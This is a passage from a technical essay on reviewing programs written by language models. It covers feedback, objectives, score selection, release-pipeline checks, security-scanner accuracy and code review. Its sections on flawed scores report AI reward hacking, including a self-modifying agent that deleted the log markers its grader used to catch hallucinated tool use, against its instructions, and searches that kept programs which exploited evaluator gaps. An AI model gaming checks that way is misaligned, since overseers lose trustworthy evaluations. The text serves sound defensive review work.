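Before a synthesis loop starts, someone decides what score the programs should maximise, what feedback the synthesizer will get on each attempt, and how to choose the version that goes into service. These decisions shape the program, but the finished code seldom records them, so a reviewer who has only the code usually cannot see the scoring rule or the rejected candidates.

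### The feedback

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) changed only the feedback the synthesizer received on its previous attempt, and kept the model, task and objective the same. The experiments used two sequential social dilemmas, which are games where behaviour that benefits one agent can leave the whole group worse off. In Cleanup, ten agents share a river and an orchard, and an agent earns one point for each apple it picks. Waste builds up in the river, and apples regrow only while the river is clean enough. An agent can fire a beam that removes waste, which benefits all ten agents, but the agent that fires it loses one point. In Gathering, apples regrow on a timer, and agents can shoot rivals to remove them for 25 steps. All ten agents run the same program, which receives each agent's number as an input and so can give them different jobs.

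An episode lasts H = 1,000 steps. If Rᵢ is the total that agent i earns in an episode and N is the number of agents, efficiency is

U = (1/H) Σᵢ Rᵢ

and equality is

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

E is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0.1 when one agent out of ten earns everything. It can fall below zero if some agents finish with a loss, because losses reduce the total in the denominator while the gaps between agents stay large.

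Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a program and refine it three times, testing every version on five random seeds. In one condition, the model received its previous code and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received four social measures, with definitions: efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect their rewards on average) and peace (the average number of agents still in play). In both conditions, Gallego instructed the model to maximise reward per agent and presented any social measures only as information. Gallego ran each combination three times.

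In Cleanup, Gemini's programs averaged 1.79 in efficiency with reward alone and 2.75 with the social measures, and their equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54. Claude's programs improved less in efficiency, from 1.14 to 1.37, but more in equality, from −0.47 to 0.09. In Gathering, efficiency was almost the same with and without the social measures, at 4.59 and 4.58 for Gemini and 3.53 and 3.47 for Claude. The size of the gain in Cleanup is uncertain because each condition had only three runs. Gemini's efficiency there ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures, so the ranges overlap a good deal.

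Gallego explains the difference between the games by feedback aliasing, in which two different faults produce the same feedback, so the model cannot work out which one to correct. In Cleanup, total reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a point and then falls. Suppose that a program with two cleaners and a program with seven both earn 150 points per agent. The first needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but the model receives the same number for both. The social measures distinguish them. Sustainability is low when there are too few cleaners, because the apples run out early, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners give up reward while the others collect the apples. Gathering has no such ambiguity, so the reward alone is enough to show which way the program should change.

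The explanation fits the results, but Gallego did not test it directly, for instance by supplying one social measure at a time. Efficiency added no information beyond the average reward, because it is that reward multiplied by a constant, N/H. The model also had its previous code, from which it could in principle have worked out how many agents were cleaning.

The example programs Gallego printed differ in the way the explanation predicts. With reward alone, the model gave the agents fixed roles. Agents 0, 5, 1 and 6 start cleaning when the waste fraction passes 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45 respectively. The other six have a threshold of 2.0, which a fraction can never reach, so they never clean. With the social measures, more agents clean as waste increases, and each cleaner moves to where its beam will remove the most waste. In Gathering, the reward-only program uses moves to chase and shoot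 rivals, while the program written with the social measures never fires.

A reviewer can find the threshold of 2.0 by reading the code, but the code doesn't show whether the synthesizer ever received information that would have exposed the threshold's effect. Reviewers should therefore ask which faults would have produced the same feedback. If the only feedback on an invoice program was the share of invoices it handled correctly, paying an invoice twice and not paying it at all would count as the same error. The synthesizer could have replaced one fault with the other between versions without changing that share.

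Sometimes the synthesizer writes part of its own feedback. In Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's loop, the model first writes code that summarises each test run, and later writes a short assessment of how the latest program compares with earlier ones. The reviewer has to read the summary code as well, because if the summary omits a fault, the only sign of it is its effect on the total reward.

### The objective

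A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), automated the design of the synthesis loop. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 edited the synthesizer's prompt, its feedback, a library of helper functions and settings such as the number of rounds. It could not change the game, the final scoring or the validation checks. After each edit, the system reran the whole loop and kept the edit if the resulting program scored higher.

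That score was efficiency in four of the eight Cleanup runs and minᵢ Rᵢ, the return of the worst-off agent, in the other four. The coding agent's instructions were otherwise identical and recommended no strategy for either score. All four runs scored on the worst-off agent's return produced an explicit way to share the cleaning. In three of these runs the agents took turns, and in the fourth they all switched together between cleaning and collecting. None of the four runs scored on efficiency produced one.

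With Gemini as the synthesizer, average efficiency was almost the same under both scores, at 3.20 when the search maximised efficiency and 3.16 when it maximised the worst-off agent's return. Equality was 0.55 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The worst-off agent lost 211 points in the first and gained 290 in the second. The difference comes down to very little code. The best efficiency run assigned cleaners with the line

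`is_cleaner = (agent_id % n_agents) < threshold_cleaners`

so the lowest-numbered agents always clean first. The best run for the worst-off agent used

`role_idx = (aid + step // 50) % 10`

to move every agent on to the next role every 50 steps.

A careful reader of the first line can tell that agent 0 always cleans, but not that a program with almost the same efficiency would have spared it, because the search never looked for one. So a reviewer needs to ask what the operator cares about that the score leaves out, and whether sacrificing it would raise the score in this task. In Gathering, where no agent has a job that lowers its own reward, runs that scored only efficiency still reached an equality above 0.94. In Cleanup with Claude as the synthesizer, making the outcome fairer lowered average efficiency from 3.12 to 2.57. The operator should decide whether to accept that loss, but can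 do so only if someone has noticed that the choice of score already settles the matter.

The synthesizer got the idea of taking turns from its prompt, where the coding agent had written a rotation formula and a warning never to give anyone a permanent cleaning job. Gallego acknowledges that the synthesizer's use of the formula is therefore unsurprising. When a search runs on two levels like this, the reviewer needs the objective and the instructions from both levels.

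People often measure only the score. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's programs outperformed reinforcement learning on tasks that included giving insulin to a simulated patient every five minutes for 20 days. The programs and the learned policies maximised the same reward function, which came from earlier work. A higher return means better treatment only to the extent that this function measures good treatment, and comparing returns cannot test whether it does.

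### Selection on a flawed score

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to select a program that exploits a flaw in the score. Suppose that legitimate programs for some task score at most 80 out of 100, and that each candidate has a 1% chance of containing a trick that scores 95 without doing the task. A search that tries n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will select the trick if any candidate contains it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten candidates, 63% for a hundred and 92% for 256, the limit on rounds in Lou and colleagues' search for complete game-playing programs. The increase comes entirely from keeping the highest score, because the synthesizer is no more likely to write the trick into any one candidate.

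Real candidates are not independent, because the search builds new programs from the ones with the best scores, and this usually makes matters worse. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population. In Vesper, the system it describes, a separate agent therefore reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and any it judges to be an exploit cannot become a parent.

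Searches have found such tricks in ordinary engineering problems. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports a search for a program that would spread work evenly among a model's experts (specialised parts of the network). One candidate achieved a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. The paper also reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model writing the programs could rewrite the whole file instead of making limited edits.

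*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should keep in limited memory. The evaluator did not check that programs stayed within the limit, and the search found one that took advantage of this. In a later run, the highest-scoring program, from round 1,264, contained changes to code marked as off limits and lacked the step that cut the list to the permitted length. The researchers discarded it and instead reported a program from round 1,073, which the search had not retained.

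A search can also produce a program that interferes with the test used to score it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code, with researchers scoring the variants. In one experiment, the score measured how well a variant avoided hallucinating tool use, meaning writing as though it had run a tool when it had not. One variant scored highly by removing the log markers that the scoring code used to detect tool use, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This hid the hallucinations from the detector without solving them. Such exploits were more frequent when the agent could read the checking functions. Hiding those functions is therefore worthwhile, but it does not fix the flaw in the score.

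The rejected candidates are useful evidence if someone kept them. If the winner scored 95 and a hundred others scored between 60 and 80, the reviewer has good reason to look for a trick, though the gap could also come from a real improvement in method. If several candidates scored about the same, the reviewer can ask whether a simpler or safer one lost by a margin too small to mean anything. The reviewer should also find out how many candidates there were, whether anyone could overrule the score, and how large an improvement the selection rule required, since in Gallego's follow-up any improvement was enough.

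### Evaluation results inside and outside the loop

Choosing the program with the highest test score can mislead even when no candidate contains a trick. Suppose that a hundred programs all have a true score of 50, and that testing adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest measured score will be about 62.5 on average. The person who reports that figure has measured it correctly, but the program will still score about 50 in service.

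A reviewer therefore has to find out whether each test result was fed back or withheld until the program was final. A result is fed back if the synthesizer receives it or someone uses it to choose between candidates. Only withheld results are independent evidence of how well the program performs, because nobody could have fitted the program to those test cases or chosen it because it happened to do well on them. The results that Zhang and colleagues withheld from Codex meet this standard.

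*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) states the problem formally for agents that do machine-learning research. The agent tries a series of models and gets feedback on each from the same validation set, D_val. After T rounds it reports its best model, ĥ, and that model's error on D_val. The true error is the expected error on new data, R(ĥ) = E[ℓ(ĥ(x), y)], where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. It can be much higher than the reported error because the agent may have adapted its model to the particular examples in D_val.

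There is evidence that selecting by validation score often picks the wrong candidate. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is probably luck on the test, and the method cannot be used in practice, because a test score used for selection is no longer withheld. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result with AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs. The programs it found beat the starting program by less in the final test than they had during the search.

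*What Fits* sets out to explain why the gap usually stays small in practice. One reason to expect a small gap is that a loop that returns a single average per round reveals very little about individual test cases. Detailed feedback, such as the failing boards that Lou and colleagues sent to their synthesizer, reveals much more. This helps the synthesizer find faults but also makes a withheld test more important.

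Reviewers should not rely on the label "held-out". In Gallego's follow-up, the system scored each finished program on seeds held out from the synthesis loop, but the coding agent that edited the loop received those scores and used them to decide which edits to keep. Across all 12 runs on both games, it kept 47 edits and discarded 46. The scores could also be very noisy. In one case, the worst-off agent scored 295 points on one set of seeds and 100 on another under the same configuration, so the coding agent raised the number of seeds from five to twelve.

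Gallego inspected the final pipelines for signs of fitting to the seeds and found none. The average score of all programs written in each round also rose almost as much as the score of the programs the system kept, so most of the improvement is probably real. But the published figures, including the gain of 290 points, may be somewhat too high because the system selected the programs using those same scores.

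A withheld test works only once. If the program fails and the team sends it back for revision, the result has become feedback, and the next version needs new test cases.

A withheld test also cannot expose a flawed objective if it uses the same score. The program that ignored 97% of the experts could get an excellent balance score on new data too. Adding more measures may not help either. When Gallego asked a model for exploits, it wrote a Cleanup program that made apples appear out of nothing and beat the average results of the legitimate Cleanup programs on both efficiency and sustainability. To test the objective, someone has to measure something the operator cares about that was not part of the score, or watch what the program does.

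### Whether reading the code would be enough

A careful reader can often find the problems a bad objective has caused by reading the program, without studying the objective, the feedback or the selection. The program does what its code specifies, whatever score it was chosen on, so a bad objective can cause harm only through something in that code. The researchers who searched for cache rules identified the missing cut by inspecting the program, and Vesper's second agent relies on the same idea. The permanent cleaners in Cleanup are visible to anyone who looks up how the code assigns roles.

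But in that case the reader already knows what to look for. Someone with no reason to think about fairness would see a sensible rule that recruits more cleaners as the waste increases. The code does not show that the worst-off agent lost 182 points in that run. That loss depends on how fast waste builds up and how often the agent fires its beam, so the reader would have to run the program and record each agent's return separately to find it. The cache program is also good code for a machine with unlimited memory, so a reader has to know about the limit that the evaluator failed to enforce to recognise the fault.

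Numbers chosen through testing are even harder to judge by reading the code. When Zhang and colleagues' two-legged walker kept falling over, Codex lowered a forward-speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two of its rules, and the walker then stayed upright in the run they illustrate. The finished code contains only 0.22, so a reader cannot tell whether that value suits walking in general or only the episodes Codex studied. The earlier version, records of the falls and a test on new random seeds would help to answer that question.

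Examining how a program was made can't replace reading its code. Gemini's Cleanup programs had the same objective and the same kind of feedback in all the runs with social measures, yet their equality ranged from 0.33 to 0.67. Knowing the process mainly helps reviewers decide what to read and test. If a reviewer learns that the score for an invoice program counted only on-time payments, they should first check what the program does when the same invoice arrives twice.

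## Automated checks before release

Software can find many faults in a generated program before anyone reads it. A release pipeline is a fixed series of automated checks that each new version must pass before it goes into service. Some checks examine the program's text, and others run the program and observe what it does.

Compiled AI, the system for generating business workflows, is one of the few with published results for its checks. Trooskens and colleagues define compiled AI by three properties. The model runs once, when it writes the program, not for each transaction. No model controls the order of steps in service, and any model call the program makes is bounded. Every artifact must pass several validation stages before release, which in their pipeline are security, syntax, execution and accuracy. Five of the paper's nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, which builds such systems, so they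 have a commercial interest in the results. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that no other system has adopted their evaluation framework.

### Parsing and permitted operations

A parser turns the program's source code into a tree of assignments, conditions, calls and other parts. If the text is not valid code, parsing fails and the pipeline rejects it. Otherwise, a checker can compare each operation in the tree with a list of forbidden operations (a block list) or permitted ones (an allow-list). An allow-list is safer because the checker then also rejects operations that nobody thought to forbid. Gallego's check on game-playing programs works as a block list, rejecting programs that open files, use the network or call `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

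Designers can also restrict what the model writes. In Compiled AI, the model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into tested templates, which handle tasks such as database access. Pawlak and colleagues describe a stricter variant in which the model writes no code. For the question about bird strikes, it would return a short description of the steps (group by species, add up the cost, keep the top five), which a function written by the developers would carry out. This is very safe, but the system can answer only the questions that the function supports.

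A list of operations cannot show whether a program uses them properly. An invoice program needs permission to make payments, and paying the wrong supplier is the same operation as paying the right one. The check also covers only the program's own code, so the libraries it calls need separate checks.

### Type checks and security scanners

A type checker examines a program without running it and finds many places where the code uses the wrong kind of value, such as text where a function expects a number. It cannot detect dollars confused with thousands of dollars, or a body mass index misread as 280, because the wrong value is still a number.

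A security scanner, or static analyzer, searches the code for patterns that often make software vulnerable. Compiled AI's security stage uses two common scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, and its own rules. They look for passwords left in the code, unsafe file paths, and places where text from outside could become part of a database query or a system command. CodeQL, a more elaborate scanner, also traces how data moves from one function to another.

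Trooskens and colleagues tested their code-safety check on 20 vulnerable programs and 20 harmless ones. It flagged 15 of the vulnerable programs, a recall of 75%, and raised no false alarms. The 87.5% in the paper's abstract is the accuracy over all 40 programs, (15 + 20)/40, and it depends on the even split. If only 5% of the programs had been vulnerable, accuracy would have been almost 99%, even though the check still missed a quarter of the vulnerable ones. With only 20 vulnerable programs in the test, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

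Larger tests on model-written code give less encouraging results. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanners' reports with human labels for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python code that three open-weight models wrote for three benchmarks. It judged security separately from the scanners, using tests on one benchmark, real attacks on another and a language model on the third. In the table, precision is the share of flagged programs that were insecure.

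| Study | Code | Scanner | Insecure before scanning | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trooskens and colleagues | 40 prepared examples | Compiled AI's own check | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 1,080 GPT-4o programs | CodeQL | 39% | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | The same programs | Semgrep | 39% | 54% | 52% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus: tasks aimed at common weaknesses | Semgrep and Bandit | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% |
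| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench: web applications | Semgrep and Bandit | 41–67% | 32–88% | 39–70% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy: tasks chosen because scanners flag the solutions | Semgrep and Bandit | 46–58% | 80–94% | 48–61% |

A scanner's recall, the share of insecure programs it flags, depends mostly on which flaws the code contains. Recall is high on RiskyPy because the benchmark includes only tasks whose solutions a scanner had already flagged, and the 88% recall on BaxBench is based on only 12 working programs. On SecEvalPlus, few of the weaknesses have a pattern that a scanner could match, so the scanner misses about 95% of the insecure programs.

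A scanner's precision means little unless it is compared with the share of all programs that are insecure, because flagging programs at random would give a precision equal to that share. On RiskyPy, the scanners did barely better than random flagging. On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were open to attack, compared with 41.0% of all its working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be open to attack than working applications overall.

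Similar overall totals can hide disagreement about individual programs. Semgrep classified 60% of the GPT-4o programs as secure and the human reviewers 61%, but the two agreed on only 65% of individual programs. Releasing only the programs that Semgrep passed would have reduced the vulnerable share from 39% to about 30%. Using CodeQL instead would have reduced it to about 32%. Using both would have helped little more, because the two scanners mostly caught the same vulnerable programs. Together they caught about 58% of them, four percentage points more than Semgrep alone.

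The choice of scanner can change which code looks safer. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code that models wrote with an ordinary assistant and with one set up for secure coding. One scanner, CodeQL, found 37 types of weakness in the ordinary code and 29 in the secure version, while another, Snyk Code, found 10 and 12 respectively.

Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was designed to provoke, so some programs they labelled secure may have had other flaws. The language model that judged RiskyPy was hard to validate, because the two human experts used for comparison agreed on only 33 of 50 programs. Still, scanners also perform poorly on code not written by models. On ten real C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, of 0.26 to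 0.55 for three scanners, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the two that Firouzi and Ghafari tested.

None of these figures measure a larger gap in scanning code-based policies. Scanners look for weaknesses that an attacker could use, but much of the harm an agent can do comes from ordinary wrong decisions. For example, a scanner may have no rule that catches a program paying every invoice twice.

### Trial runs in a sandbox

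A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching real accounts, files or networks. The pipeline runs the program there on test inputs and records whether it finishes, how it handles errors and whether its output has the right form. This catches crashes, endless loops and attempts to reach outside the sandbox, including those made by a library. Pawlak and colleagues also keep their programs sandboxed after release. The programs run in an isolated part of a browser page, and any call to an outside service goes through a proxy that permits only listed addresses.

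A trial run tests only the situations that come up during it. Gallego used a smoke test, a short run to see whether a program crashes. It lasted 50 steps, while a normal game lasts 1,000. In one of the Cleanup programs, an agent starts cleaning only when the waste passes 45%. If the waste stays below that level for the first 50 steps, the smoke test never runs that agent's cleaning code. Similarly, a test on March's invoices will not run a rule that applies only in December.

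Gallego also found that a model asked to cheat could write policies that passed both the syntax check and the smoke test. The defence is to run the environment as a separate process and give the policy read-only access to what it needs to observe. The pipeline also hashes the environment's state, producing a short fingerprint that changes if the state does, to confirm that the policy has not altered it. Gallego found no sign of such cheating when the model wasn't asked to cheat, but recommends designing checks for an adversary at least as capable as the synthesizer.

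### Comparison with known answers

In the accuracy stage, the last of the four, the pipeline runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known and rejects it if too many of its answers are wrong. Only this stage is designed to catch programs that run without errors but give wrong results. On Compiled AI's benchmark of 400 function-calling requests, every program passed the syntax and execution stages at the first attempt. Sixteen then failed the accuracy stage, without which the operator would have released them unaware of the errors. The other 384 tasks (96%) were completed.

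A comparison catches only errors that affect what it compares. Pawlak and colleagues tested programs that analysed a table of disasters. One test required a program's yearly death counts to add up to the table's total within 0.5%, so a program that put some of the deaths in the wrong year would pass that test.

Known answers also cost money, because someone has to work them out. Without them, a pipeline can still check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. For programs that extract holdings from bank statements, Pawlak and colleagues check whether quantity times price matches the stated value. A person then compares the sum of the holdings with the total printed on the statement. These checks also work on new statements, so the operator can keep using them after release.

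Trooskens and colleagues claim that their pipeline rejects 4% of programs and achieves 100% reliability after release with the rest. This follows almost automatically from how they measured it, because they removed the programs that gave wrong answers, and the remaining programs are deterministic, so each will keep giving the right answer to the case it has already passed. The result does not cover new inputs, which a released program has to handle. They also describe it as a "simulated ablation", so it does not come from programs in service.

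A perfect test score proves more about new inputs when there are more test cases. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in service, and testers draw n of those inputs at random. The program passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100 and p = 3%, this is about 5%, so a perfect score on 100 invoices is compatible with about 300 wrong payments in the next 10,000. The score proves even less if the synthesizer received the results on those 100 invoices.

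### How much of the program the tests reach

Test coverage measures how much of a program's code ran during testing. Statement coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of possible condition outcomes that occurred. Both help find code that no test has reached, but neither shows that the tested code is correct.

If a program has ten yes-or-no conditions in a row, two tests can be enough for full branch coverage, one where every condition is true and one where every condition is false. But the conditions can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a fault may appear in only one of them. Even testing every combination would not cover every value. If a program should automatically pay invoices of up to $10,000, tests with $500 and $50,000 reach both branches but do not reveal that someone wrote "less than" where the rule needed "less than or equal to".

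Coverage also cannot reveal a missing rule, because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run. An invoice program that never checks for duplicates can reach 100% coverage.

Generated programs may need more test cases than programs written by people. Trooskens and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a piece of code plus one. It averaged 23.8 for their generated programs, and they give 8 for human code.

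### What an imperfect filter lets through

A check that catches most unsafe programs can still leave an operator with several in service. Let u be the share of candidates that are unsafe, r the filter's recall and f the share of safe candidates that it wrongly rejects. The unsafe share of the accepted programs is

u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

If 100 of 1,000 candidate programs are unsafe, a filter with Compiled AI's measured recall of 75% and no false alarms rejects 75 of them and accepts the other 25 along with all 900 safe programs. The chance that any single accepted program is unsafe is then 25/925, or 2.7%, a large improvement on 10%. But if an operator releases 100 independent programs that passed, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. With a recall of 5%, as on SecEvalPlus, the filter would barely reduce the unsafe share, from 10% to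 9.5%.

The 94% applies only to independent programs. A hundred copies of one program are either all safe or all unsafe, so the chance that any are unsafe is 2.7%. For programs that the same synthesizer writes from similar instructions, the chance is probably between 2.7% and 94%.

A second filter with the same recall would reduce the unsafe share from 2.7% to 0.7% if its misses were unrelated to the first filter's. The GPT-4o results suggest that scanners with similar rules tend to miss the same programs, so a test that attacks the running program is likely to catch more of the remaining unsafe programs than another scanner would.

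### Returning error messages to the synthesizer

When a program fails a check, the pipeline can discard it and request a new one, or send the error message back to the synthesizer for a revision. Compiled AI and Gallego's loop both send the message back, and Gallego's loop allows up to three attempts. Revising this way is harmless for a syntax error, because the fault is gone once the code parses, but a revision can remove a security scanner's alert without fixing the flaw.

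Lunghi and colleagues measured how often this happens by interrupting models as they wrote code and giving them Semgrep's alerts. With DeepSeek, the alert went away and a previously insecure program still worked in 92 cases. The program was still insecure in 28 of these (30%). With the larger of two Qwen2.5 models, the program was still insecure in 20 of 35 such cases (57%). These shares are upper limits on the rate of failed repairs, because some programs may have had a second, unrelated flaw.

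In the example of 1,000 candidates, the filter rejected 75. If the synthesizer revises each rejected program until it passes, and 30% of the revisions remove the alert without fixing the flaw, about 22 more unsafe programs are accepted. The unsafe share of accepted programs then rises from 2.7% to about 4.8%. Replacing the rejected programs with fresh candidates that pass the same filter would have kept the share at 2.7%. Returning the filter's messages to the synthesizer therefore makes the accepted programs less safe on average whenever more than 2.7% of the revisions pass with a flaw.

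Scanner results overstate progress when models have used the scanner's feedback. Lunghi and colleagues compared four ways of using this feedback across three models on RiskyPy. In all 12 comparisons, significantly more programs worked and had no alerts, but in only two, both with DeepSeek, were significantly more programs both working and secure. In one of these, feedback during writing raised DeepSeek's share of working programs without alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%, and its share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model achieved nearly the same share of working, secure programs, 63.5%, by criticising its own code without a scanner.

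Models may also follow an alert that is wrong for the task. The BaxBench applications had to accept connections from outside their container, but Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task first, yet the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable. Pawlak and colleagues noticed something similar when an automatic log recorded an extraction as complete and the user said it was not: the model tended to rely on the log.

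A revision can also remove a safeguard without triggering an alert, because scanners look for dangerous code and seldom detect the loss of protective code. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models improve programs over repeated rounds. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the programs had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. When the team had a scanner reject any revision that introduced a new alert, the share of programs that lost protection in ways no scanner rule covers rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

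Their remedy was to list each program's safeguards, such as the functions that validate input, and reject any revision that dropped one. With this check and a limit on the size of each change, the share fell to 2.1%. A language model did the counting, so the exact figures are uncertain. The remedy would still suit an invoice program well, because the pipeline could reject any version that no longer checks for duplicates.

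The pipeline also has to repeat every check after each revision, since a correction for one stage can break code that had passed an earlier one. In Compiled AI's published procedure, a program that fails a stage goes back to the model to be rewritten and then straight on to the next stage. If the procedure were followed literally, a program rewritten after failing the accuracy stage would go into service without further checks. The listing is probably simplified, because the paper says elsewhere that the system does not deploy broken programs.

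An operator who gives the model feedback from checks can reserve at least one check, such as a set of attacks on the running program, for the final version. Lunghi and colleagues also recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them, because telling the model to ignore them did not work.

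## What human and model reviewers find when they read the program

A scanner checks a program against rules written in advance. A reader can also notice that a rule is missing or makes no sense for the task, which is a large part of the case for code-based policies. Trooskens and colleagues claim that every decision by a program like theirs traces to a specific line of code. Zhang and colleagues call their programs "interpretable decision rules rather than opaque action mappings". Both claims are mostly true of the programs they print, but someone who can follow a program may still miss what is wrong with it.

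### A review of the insurance program

The program that decides whether an insurer will cover a GLP-1 drug is a good test for reviewers because the paper also prints its specification. The specification requires BMI to be between 10 and 100, but the printed program doesn't check this. It only checks that A1C, the blood-sugar measure, is between 3 and 20.

The patient in the table has no diabetes and her earlier treatment failed, so the insurer should cover the drug only if her BMI is at least 30. Her BMI is 28 and her A1C is 5.6.

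| What the model extracts | Result under the specification | Result in the printed program |
|---|---|---|
| BMI 28, A1C 5.6 (correct) | Denied | Denied |
| BMI 280, A1C 5.6 | Stopped as invalid | Approved |
| BMI 38, A1C 5.6 | Approved | Approved |
| BMI 28, A1C 56 | Denied | Referred to a person |
| BMI 28, A1C 0 | Denied | Denied, with the A1C check skipped |

A lost decimal point can therefore turn a denial into an approval. The program also fails to catch the A1C of 0, although it should catch every value below 3. The check starts with `if clinical_data.a1c and not`, and Python treats 0 as false, so the program skips the check. This is harmless here because A1C does not affect the decision. But if someone repaired the program by copying this line to check BMI, the program would wrongly deny a patient whose BMI of 35 the model had misread as 0.

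Adding the missing range check would not catch a BMI of 28 misread as 38. It also would not catch the model wrongly reporting a diabetes diagnosis, which leads straight to approval, because a yes-or-no answer cannot be out of range. A good reviewer would raise both problems with whoever wrote the specification.

The approval at a BMI of 280 traces to the line that compares BMI with 30. That line is correct, but another is missing, so nobody will find the fault by tracing decisions back through the code. A reviewer has to look for the code that implements each requirement in the specification. A comment in the program may discourage this search, because it labels the A1C check "hallucination validation", and a hurried reader could assume that the program validates everything the model extracts.

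The specification attaches the BMI check to the extraction step, so the working system may perform it there. The reviewer would have to read the extraction function, which the paper does not print, before reporting a defect. Even a short program can take a while to review if it calls other functions.

### Branches and length

Trooskens and colleagues' generated programs have an average cyclomatic complexity of 23.8, which suggests that many of them are harder to read than this one. To compute the measure, draw a function as a graph in which each node is a stretch of code without branches and each edge is a possible jump between stretches. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity is

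V = E − N + 2,

which equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The insurance program has three such decisions, so V = 4, or 6 with tools that also count each "and" inside a condition. By this measure it is very simple, and its printed code still lacks the check its specification requires.

A program with V = 23 can be easy or hard to read, depending on how its decisions are arranged. Code that compares a value with 22 alternatives in turn has 23 possible routes through it. Code with 22 separate conditions, one after another, also has V = 23 but has about 4.2 million possible routes. Trooskens and colleagues attribute the high average V of their generated programs to long lists of alternatives, which are fairly easy to read. They also don't say what human code they compared these programs with. For both reasons, the comparison is weak evidence that generated programs are harder to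 read.

Zhang and colleagues print four complete programs for StarCraft battles, ranging from about 20 lines to more than 170. The main rules in the longest one are easy to follow. Its Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, retreat when an enemy Zealot, which fights at close range, comes within 2.8 map units. For the first few steps after a shot, they retreat from any Zealot within 5.7 units. The program's own Zealots attack the enemy Stalker with the lowest value of

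0.2h + 0.1s + 2d/9,

where h and s are the fractions of health and shield it has left, and d is its distance in map units. A reader can work out that the difference between full health and near death counts for no more than 0.9 map units of distance, so the Zealots will mostly attack whichever Stalker is nearest. Nobody could learn that by looking at the weights of a neural network.

The same program contains rules for Marines, although neither side in this battle has any. It uses the length of the observation to distinguish between four maps, so a reader first has to work out which parts of the code can run.

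Some rules are easy to read but hard to explain. The 20-line program starts its battle by sending units 0 and 1 west, unit 2 south and the other three east. Another program has a rule that applies only to unit 5, and only on step 4. No comment explains either rule. A reviewer could delete each rule and replay the battle to see whether it matters, or look for the reason in the synthesizer's records.

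### Fitted numbers inside the code

Code that consists mostly of fitted numbers is much less useful to a reader. The cheetah controller that Codex built from ten recorded runs uses kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts the action in a new state s from recorded states that resemble it. In its standard form,

a(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(s, sᵢ),

where the sᵢ are recorded states, k measures how similar s is to each of them, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ. The ten runs contain 10,000 steps, so the sum may have up to 10,000 terms. The controller scored 41.03, about the same as the runs it learned from, which averaged 40.89.

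A programmer can understand this formula in a minute without learning how the cheetah will move, because the code could be the same if the recordings showed a cheetah falling over.

Two controllers for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show how much depends on the stored data. Both predict actions by regression on recorded examples. One uses 48,000 examples from long recordings with high average rewards. The other uses 24,000, most of them chosen because good rewards followed within the next hundred steps. The first controller scored 45.81 and lasted 466 steps on average, while the second scored 12.52 and lasted 190. Their code also differed somewhat, so the choice of examples may not explain the whole gap. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the two projects first diverged in the scripts that selected the examples, and those scripts are not part of the finished controller.

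A controller for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, did even worse. Codex selected it because it reproduced recorded actions more accurately in states that had led to high rewards. In the final evaluation it scored 3.72, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and moved backwards in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Zhang and colleagues worked this out from the rewards alone. Each step earns one point for staying upright plus the forward speed, minus a control cost of at most 0.006. If an episode lasts T steps and earns a total reward R, the robot's net forward movement is therefore at most

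Δt(R − T + 0.006T),

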